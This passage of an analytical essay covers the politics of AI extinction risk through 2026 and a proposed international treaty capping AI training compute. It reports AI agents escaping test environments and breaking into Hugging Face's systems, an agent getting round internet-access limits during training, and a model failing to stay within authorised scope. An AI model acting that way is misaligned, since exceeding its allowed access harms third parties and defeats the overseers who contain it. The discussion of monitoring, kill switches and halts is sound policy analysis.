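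Politicians were much more receptive to these signatories than to Yudkowsky, but the statement may not be the reason. Roll Call suggests that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had heard the message, but the remark it quotes, that the Senate had "got to move fast", dates from 18 May, twelve days before the statement came out. He and his staff had already met more than 100 executives, scientists and other experts. President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight later that year, and Donald Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper complained that Congress had made too little progress in the three years since Democrats formed a working group on AI. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

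Sceptics could cite two statements Altman made that spring. On 16 May he told senators that government intervention would be critical. A week later he said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's proposed AI law, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. It is easier to support regulation in general than a law that applies to your own product, though an executive can honestly favour one set of rules and oppose another.

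### A book and a call for prohibition

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, and in October a coalition ranging from Meghan Markle to Steve Bannon called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The coalition's request went far beyond the 2023 statement, though the coalition didn't claim, as Yudkowsky and Soares had, that catastrophe was nearly certain.

*Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, collects remarks by American politicians who seem to take the danger seriously. One called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Another said that the race to be first in AI might be "the race to be the first to lose control". Several of the most striking remarks date from the summer of 2025, before the book went on sale, so its readers can't have been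 responsible for them. Some politicians also had other concerns. One who refused to vote for "skynet" was objecting to a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states.

No government adopted the prohibition on superintelligence called for in October 2025. In December, the Trump administration made powerful AI hardware easier for China to buy. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

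### Break-ins, then a resignation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the closed environment of a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous abilities in AI, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that about a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced that its models had also escaped from tests and reached real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

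That month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The *Wall Street Journal* published the story that evening, and within about 20 minutes Coxon explained his decision in posts on X. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

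Coxon made a narrower accusation than many headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, as in an assurance game. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

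Several colleagues backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, added that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger also wrote that he considered the risk from present models low but worried that AI systems might improve themselves until they became superintelligent.

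None of these people claimed that catastrophe was nearly certain. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone and described the risk as "more than 10%". Someone almost sure of catastrophe would probably give a higher figure. Other prominent warnings are in a similar range. Hinton has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, and Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the companies' project to Russian roulette, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the risk would be about 17%.

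### The first replies

Politicians responded within days. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, as saying that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell" and pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, asked the Speaker to convene a special session on AI. Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development.

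In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers wanted a bill to ban it, but the prime minister's office refused to support the bill. Fortune (2026) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place.

Two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives answered Coxon's post with calls to regulate AI, according to a count repeated by The Daily Wire, a conservative news site. Only three of the 22 were Republicans, though *Fortune*'s business editor called the American response bipartisan.

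Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, but was concerned about what would happen if the United States didn't "win AI". Within days he was calling the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media.

### Rejecting the warning, or distrusting it

Trump didn't explain why the researchers were wrong about the technology. He argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That power is a reason to think new laws are unnecessary if the danger is a company breaking into somebody's computers, since prosecutors can act afterwards, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to prosecute.

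In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a much better case for rejecting the extinction claim. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents without alarming results. He thinks the agents behind the summer's attacks were unusual because their developers gave them hacking tools, removed the model's guardrails, put few checks on what they could do, and left them running for long periods without supervision. He doesn't believe that agents of this kind can become superintelligent by themselves, because the abilities of language models are too uneven.

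Newport still wants the companies to stop working on these agents, and suggests that Congress might have to act. So a person can reject the extinction claim and support a stricter measure than many politicians who were alarmed by it do. His account of the break-ins is a good reason not to treat them as proof that all AI is slipping out of control. But it doesn't refute Hubinger, who also thinks present models pose little risk. The two disagree about what later systems will be able to do, which the break-ins can't settle.

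Other critics distrusted the people giving the warning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that some investors thought could reach $2 trillion, and a warning that its technology might end the world also makes that technology sound powerful. The company could also gain from strict rules that its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. The Daily Wire makes this argument, notes that three advocacy groups funded by the same Anthropic investor had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes, and concludes that Anthropic was behind the whole affair.

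The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Groups that campaign on AI risk would share such a post quickly whether or not Anthropic had arranged it. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) also reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his OpenAI shares. The general suspicion is more reasonable. Outsiders can't inspect the unreleased models that frighten people inside these companies, and Axios admitted that the warnings were impossible to validate. A listener who suspects a motive should give the warning less weight, but the motive doesn't make it false. The Daily Wire itself thinks the government should take the risk seriously.

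### Accepting a weaker claim

Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, both talked about "catastrophic risks", a phrase that covers cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as extinction. The bills under discussion in September reflected this broad scope. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also have let the government block dangerous models and overridden state AI laws. A House bill would require powerful models to have a "kill switch".

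These politicians weren't necessarily avoiding the argument. Hubinger had claimed a risk of more than 10%, just above the single builder's threshold but far too low to justify expensive enforcement against others. Testing rules would be useful even if the extinction claim was wrong, because AI agents had already broken into real systems. For someone who accepts near certainty, though, a kill switch would be of little use, because a sufficiently capable machine could stop anyone from pressing it.

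### Competition with China

The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters that companies could slow down voluntarily, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its "edge to China". Trump had made much the same argument. If only American companies stopped, somebody else could still build a superintelligence, and the United States might have less influence over how it was built. A politician who thinks the risk of extinction is tiny and fears Chinese dominance has good reason to oppose a US-only moratorium. But the argument doesn't apply if countries stop together, an option Johnson didn't discuss.

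Trump and Xi Jinping began to talk about the danger. At a meeting in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do the same, so the dialogue's name isn't evidence that the two governments are discussing machines that greatly outperform humans.

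On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of the talks that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control.

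The agreement on military decisions doesn't limit what either country can build. On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A Chinese official who heard that speech would have little reason to trust the United States to hold back. The alert channel is more promising, because it will be harder for either government to assume that the other isn't worried if each hears promptly about the other's accidents.

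### Pacing and pauses

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

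The chief executives agreed most readily to evaluations, which don't slow any company down by themselves. If an evaluator reports a danger, someone still has to decide to stop. Coordinating the pace of development is harder because it works only if every leading company takes part, and competitors who agree among themselves to delay products may break competition law. Companies therefore have good reason to want the government involved.

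Some companies paused some of their work. In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company responded by pausing other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

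These pauses weaken the claim that no company can stop while its rivals continue, since OpenAI gave up a product release during fierce competition. But each pause was limited to particular work, and the company that ordered it decided when it would end. Such a pause makes sense if the problem is a fault that engineers can find and repair. It would do much less about the problem Hubinger described, the lack of a plan for aligning a superintelligence. By December, advocates of regulation were complaining to AP that the companies were still developing more advanced models.

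### The White House accord

On 29 September, exactly three weeks after Coxon's resignation, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary promises. The companies agreed to four layers of checks, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

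1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and keep them from gaining access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The signatories clearly had the summer's break-ins in mind. The four layers do not require a company to stop if the auditor finds a problem nobody can fix, and the board committee that would have to act belongs to the company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

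On 3 December 2026, US administration officials met representatives of the companies that had signed the AI accord and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January deadline. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

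Voluntary measures are faster to adopt than laws. The White House obtained six signatures in three weeks, while the Senate couldn't agree on a draft. Companies also know their own systems better than legislators do, and can change their controls when the technology changes. But companies can drop those controls just as easily, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause.

### Binding law

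A law would apply to every developer in the country, so a careful company wouldn't have to trust its domestic rivals to be careful too. Opponents reasonably worry about badly written rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies might use safety concerns to obtain regulations that serve as a "moat" against competitors. His agency is still investigating several leading AI companies under existing consumer law.

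Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. But by 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz saying he was "frustrated" that there was still no bipartisan agreement.

California acted faster. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Coxon can't have inspired the law, since the legislature had already passed the bill. The Indian Express notes that an OpenAI executive announced the company's support for it around the time Newsom's office announced the signing.

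Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show that people were voting about extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which many people blame for higher electricity bills.

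More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed a caucus on AI safety. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting her bill on advanced AI to add audits and disclosure for systems that help build their successors. Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency, and he has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all work on the most advanced AI.

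This had not led to a federal law by early December, and passing one would be difficult. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. They need 60 votes to end debate on most bills in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override him.

### Argument or incident

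The four episodes look rather like an experiment on what makes governments respond.

| Episode | Who warned | Strength of the claim | What had just happened | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Time* article, March 2023 | Yudkowsky | Near certain if anyone builds it | Release of GPT-4 | Nothing |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Over 350 researchers, executives and engineers | Possible, with no figure | Rapid spread of ChatGPT | US executive order, later rescinded |
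| Book and call for prohibition, autumn 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, then a broad coalition | Near certain in the book, no figure in the call | No incident like those of 2026 | No prohibition |
| Resignation and replies, September 2026 | Anthropic researchers | "Could" happen; more than 10% | Break-ins by AI agents | Voluntary accord and talks with China |

Experts had been making much the same argument for years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, 6.1 million people saw his post. About a million saw the post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon, who was far less senior than Hinton, reached over 100 million. If the argument was much the same, something else must explain the difference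 in reach, and it may be the break-ins.

But the letter from more than 1,100 employees also followed the attack on Hugging Face, and its signatories were far more senior than Coxon. Lichtenberg finds no comparable political response to it, so an incident and an argument together weren't enough to produce one in July. Most people in Engagious's focus groups that summer hadn't heard of the attack. Coxon may have succeeded because he gave journalists a personal story, or because serving colleagues confirmed what he had written while an election was eight weeks away.

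Lichtenberg offers two further explanations. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, so many people already disliked the industry. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claim.

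The four episodes differ in at least as many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. The incident and the argument also affected how people saw each of them. Coxon told Axios that the summer's break-ins had made the danger evident. People who had already heard the argument about loss of control could see the attack on Hugging Face as an early example of it, while others saw an ordinary security failure. The order of events is little help either. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced his bill on advanced AI in June, before the break-ins, and Thune was already describing the Senate bill as a response to catastrophic risks in July, before Coxon resigned.

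The comparison also doesn't show whether claims of near certainty put politicians off. Yudkowsky's article and book led to the least government action, but both warnings came from outside the AI companies, when no AI system had recently broken into anything. The politicians who called for new laws in September 2026 were responding to people who worked at an AI company and thought the risk was sizeable. Those politicians didn't need to believe that catastrophe was nearly certain, and few have said they believe it.

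## What an agreed halt would require

Nothing that governments or companies adopted in 2026 would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Members of both houses of Congress have asked MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, what legislation would help, according to its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published the text of a proposed agreement for a coalition of countries led by the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain the articles and compare them with past arms-control treaties. They call their numbers guesses and admit that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt such an agreement.

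### What the agreement would forbid

Countries that joined would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that ability safely, or predict before training what a new system will be able to do. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limits on the arithmetic operations used to train a model and on the chips that perform them, both of which inspectors can count.

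| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Training below those caps | More than 10²² operations | Advance approval, monitoring and a list of permitted methods |
| Small-scale training | Up to 10²² operations | No restriction |
| Keeping a cluster of chips outside declared facilities | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Ban |

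The H100 is one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster also counts as too large if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them.

The cap on new models is below current levels. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a cap below existing levels. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

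People could keep using existing models, which would limit the lost benefits. The coalition could also make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the cap. But during the halt, the world would go without whatever more capable general models might have contributed, perhaps including new medicines.

The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea, but a cap on computing power would soon stop working without this ban.

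### Sixteen chips for five years

An H100 can in theory perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that each one manages 4 × 10¹⁴. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the agreement leaves unmonitored, would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations. A model trained secretly on that cluster for five years would have a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Reaching a hundred times the cap would take about 500 years.

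The cap on further training is much easier to break. The same sixteen chips would reach 10²³ operations in six months, so their owner could download a powerful existing model and illegally retrain it in that time. They would pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days. Scher and colleagues estimate about a week, assuming the chips run at full speed.

Better algorithms weaken all the limits. The draft uses an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. If research continued at that rate, sixteen chips could match today's five-year run much sooner:

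| Further years of research | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2 months |

A patient cheat would do best to wait about eighteen months before starting, and would finish two and a half years from now. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to lower the limit on undeclared chips from sixteen to five after one year, and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of about seven on its own. Each year without an agreement is like tripling the cap.

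Hidden clusters are the other weakness. A hundred groups of sixteen chips would cost about $50 million, which many governments and some individuals could afford. If they worked together perfectly, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in 18 days. The draft forbids this by treating chips that share a task as one cluster, wherever they are, but that doesn't make them easier to find. Slow connections help a little, because chips waste a lot of time when they exchange data over the ordinary internet. At a tenth of full efficiency, the hundred clusters would need six months. The sixteen-chip limit therefore works well against a single small cheat, but a government that can hide many sites could get around it.

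### Chips that companies have already sold

Each country would have 120 days to locate its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and give the coalition a register of the chips. Countries would then update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Old ones are harder to track, and some critics think tracking them isn't worth the effort, since new production will soon outnumber them.

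Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the total. The arithmetic supports them, since a country with a million H100s and a 99% complete register would have 10,000 unregistered chips. Working together, those could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in less than ten months. Governments would look for them by combining sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity data, satellite images and tips from insiders. Ten thousand chips in one building would be hard to hide because they use so much power, but the same number spread across hundreds of offices would be much harder to find.

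Inspectors must also be able to tell whether declared chips are training a new model or running an old one. Engineers may eventually build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access.

The draft relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to monitor research. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could keep track of them. If a secret project needs 50 researchers and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 64%. In a country that punishes informers' families, each researcher's chance of reporting might be 0.2%, which would reduce the project's chance of exposure to about 10% a year.

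These gaps matter less to a government that thinks superintelligence is more dangerous. As in the earlier example of two rivals, a government nearly certain of catastrophe could tolerate much weaker checks than one that puts the risk at 10%.

### Who inspects, and who controls the inspectors

The United States and China would form an executive council, which could admit other members later. New decisions would need both countries' agreement, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the system day to day. Any training run above 10²² operations could begin only with American and Chinese inspectors present and with their written approval. Both countries could also use their own satellites and spies to check compliance.

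This arrangement assumes that neither country would trust an international agency to check the other. Because the council approves challenge inspections of suspected sites, negotiators would have to make sure that neither country could use the rule on joint agreement to block an inspection of its own facilities.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China doesn't recognise it as a state, so an agreed halt might have to cover Taiwan without making it a party. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a separate arrangement that includes the United States.

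Another objection is that the agreement would concentrate power. Governments could abuse a system that gathers AI chips in a few places, monitors training and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the world's most powerful technology.

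That comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but someone who doubts that anybody can build it would see new surveillance for no benefit. Two governments would also decide what kinds of AI everyone else could develop. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, transparency and controls shared between countries. Legislatures could also make the powers expire unless they vote to renew them.

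### What happens to violators

The coalition would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and a refusal to supply chips or the machines that make them. Nuclear history suggests that these measures would work against most countries but not all. The non-proliferation treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them. The world has survived these four countries getting nuclear weapons, but if the near-certainty claim is true, it would not survive even one country building superintelligence.

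The draft therefore also provides for "Protective Actions", which could include disabling a persistent violator's chips. Gathering chips in declared facilities makes them easier to disable, and Scher and colleagues expect the threat of this to discourage cheating. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had proposed a related kind of deterrence without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that rivals would sabotage any project that threatened to give one state dominance, at first through covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

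Such threats are believable partly because a state could have good reason to carry them out. Suppose an attack would certainly stop a rival's project but might start a war. The attacker counts war as a loss of 5, catastrophe as a loss of 10, as before, and the rival's success as a loss of 1. At a 95% risk of catastrophe, letting the project finish means an average loss of 9.55, so the state has reason to attack even if war is certain to follow. At a 10% risk, the average loss is 1.9, and the state has reason to attack if the chance of war is below 38%. Nearly half of that 1.9 comes from the possibility that the rival succeeds. A government could therefore use force without believing that catastrophe is likely.

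This calculation makes an attack look better than it is, because sabotage usually delays a project without ending it, and a war between nuclear powers could be much worse than a loss of 5. The attacker might also be wrong about what its rival is doing. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any year that a country is running a secret project, and a 90% chance that intelligence agencies would detect it. If they also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without a project, a government that bombed data centres at every alarm would be right only about 15% of the time. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, it would be right about 65% of the time. Deterrence is therefore much safer with inspections, but even then a government should inspect again before it attacks.

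None of this provides a safe way to force a major power to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Sanctions could put pressure on a smaller country that kept developing AI, but they would probably be too weak against the United States or China, and using force against either could start a nuclear war. In an assurance game, it is safer and more useful to persuade the other side that the danger is real than to attack.

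### What would end the halt

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions but leave the details open. Alignment researchers would need a record of success over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. Scher and colleagues think meeting these conditions could take decades. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt anyone can count on it being enough.

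Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try also applies to a halt, because ending it would still require a judgment about a system nobody had tested. A long halt would give researchers more time to find a theory of why a method should keep working in stronger systems, but they might not find one.

The halt would also have to last long enough. A halt with a 2% chance of failing each year has about a two-thirds chance of lasting twenty years. At 5% a year, the chance falls to 36%. A joint project would help near the end, when research has lowered the perceived risk, because a country that expects a share in the result has less reason to break away.

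### Two bills and a plan for pacing

An international agreement binds governments, which then need national laws to bind companies. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply it to American businesses. Two bills introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence domestically before any international agreement to halt it exists. Amodei's pacing proposal would slow development without a ban.

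| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| What it would stop | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI until new rules exist | Superintelligence, with restrictions on its "precursors" | Nothing outright |
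| Main means | A new federal department, prison sentences and forced closure of companies | Government powers to monitor and restrict inputs | Outside evaluators and coordination on speed |
| Abroad | International agreements and export controls | British leadership towards a worldwide ban | Global cooperation |
| Position in December 2026 | Not law | Not law, and without government support | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators |

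Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and that new advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The government could also dissolve companies, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The new department the bill would create would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (Orlando Advocate). The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

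People can support the bill without believing that catastrophe is near certain, as two AI company employees show. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, went further, calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, which he introduced on 8 September. It is a private member's bill, one brought by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills rarely become law. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, is on 13 November, and it is likely to make little progress after that.

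Both bills define superintelligence partly by what it could do. Sobel's bill covers an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The American bill's definition includes the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. It may also cover much weaker systems, since a summary cited in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

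A ban on a dangerous ability does little if regulators discover the ability only after someone has built the system. Sanders and Casar try to solve this by pausing all advanced AI first. Casar also said that their bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Sobel's bill instead restricts precursors, the resources that developers need. Its effect would depend largely on where ministers set the limits. Limiting chips or computing operations, as MIRI proposes, is one way to restrict precursors.

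AI that helps with AI research could also undermine MIRI's limits. The sponsors of the American bill say that current systems can already automate research into smarter systems. If that is right, capping new training might not be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people run existing models. Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive measures, which they give as a reason not to wait.

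Miotti, whose organisation wants a ban, overstates the case in objecting that pacing would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. If superintelligence is four years away and alignment would take six, halving the speed of development would give researchers eight years, which is enough. But if alignment would take thirty, pacing would only postpone the catastrophe. It might also slow alignment research if researchers need advanced models to study. Pacing makes most sense for people who think alignment is difficult but close to a solution, and much less for those who accept the near-certainty claim.

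### How high the risk has to be

Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate their agreement. Whether it is depends on the cost of the agreement and on how bad people think extinction is. In the earlier example of a government paying to enforce a halt, the halt lowered the chance that somebody builds superintelligence from 80% to 40%. With the same invented values, these are the levels of risk at which it becomes worthwhile:

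| Cost of the halt | Risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 77% |

A loss of 0.1 might represent the burden of chip registers and inspections, and a loss of 1 might also include decades of forgone benefits. If enforcement had a 60% chance of starting a war, and the war counted as a loss of 5, the expected loss would be 3. Only this last kind of halt requires catastrophe to be close to near certain. But the table assumes that extinction is ten times as bad as success is good. If it is 99 times as bad, the benefit of a halt at a 10% risk is 3.6, which outweighs even a loss of 3. Scher and colleagues' claim about 10% therefore holds for people who weigh extinction very heavily, but not for many others.

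Some measures make sense even if the risk of catastrophe is much lower, because they also help with other problems. A chip register would make smuggling harder, and outside evaluators might find ordinary security faults. The strongest argument for banning research is that a long halt would fail without a ban, so people who want only a short pause have much less reason to accept one.

### If control already seems to be slipping

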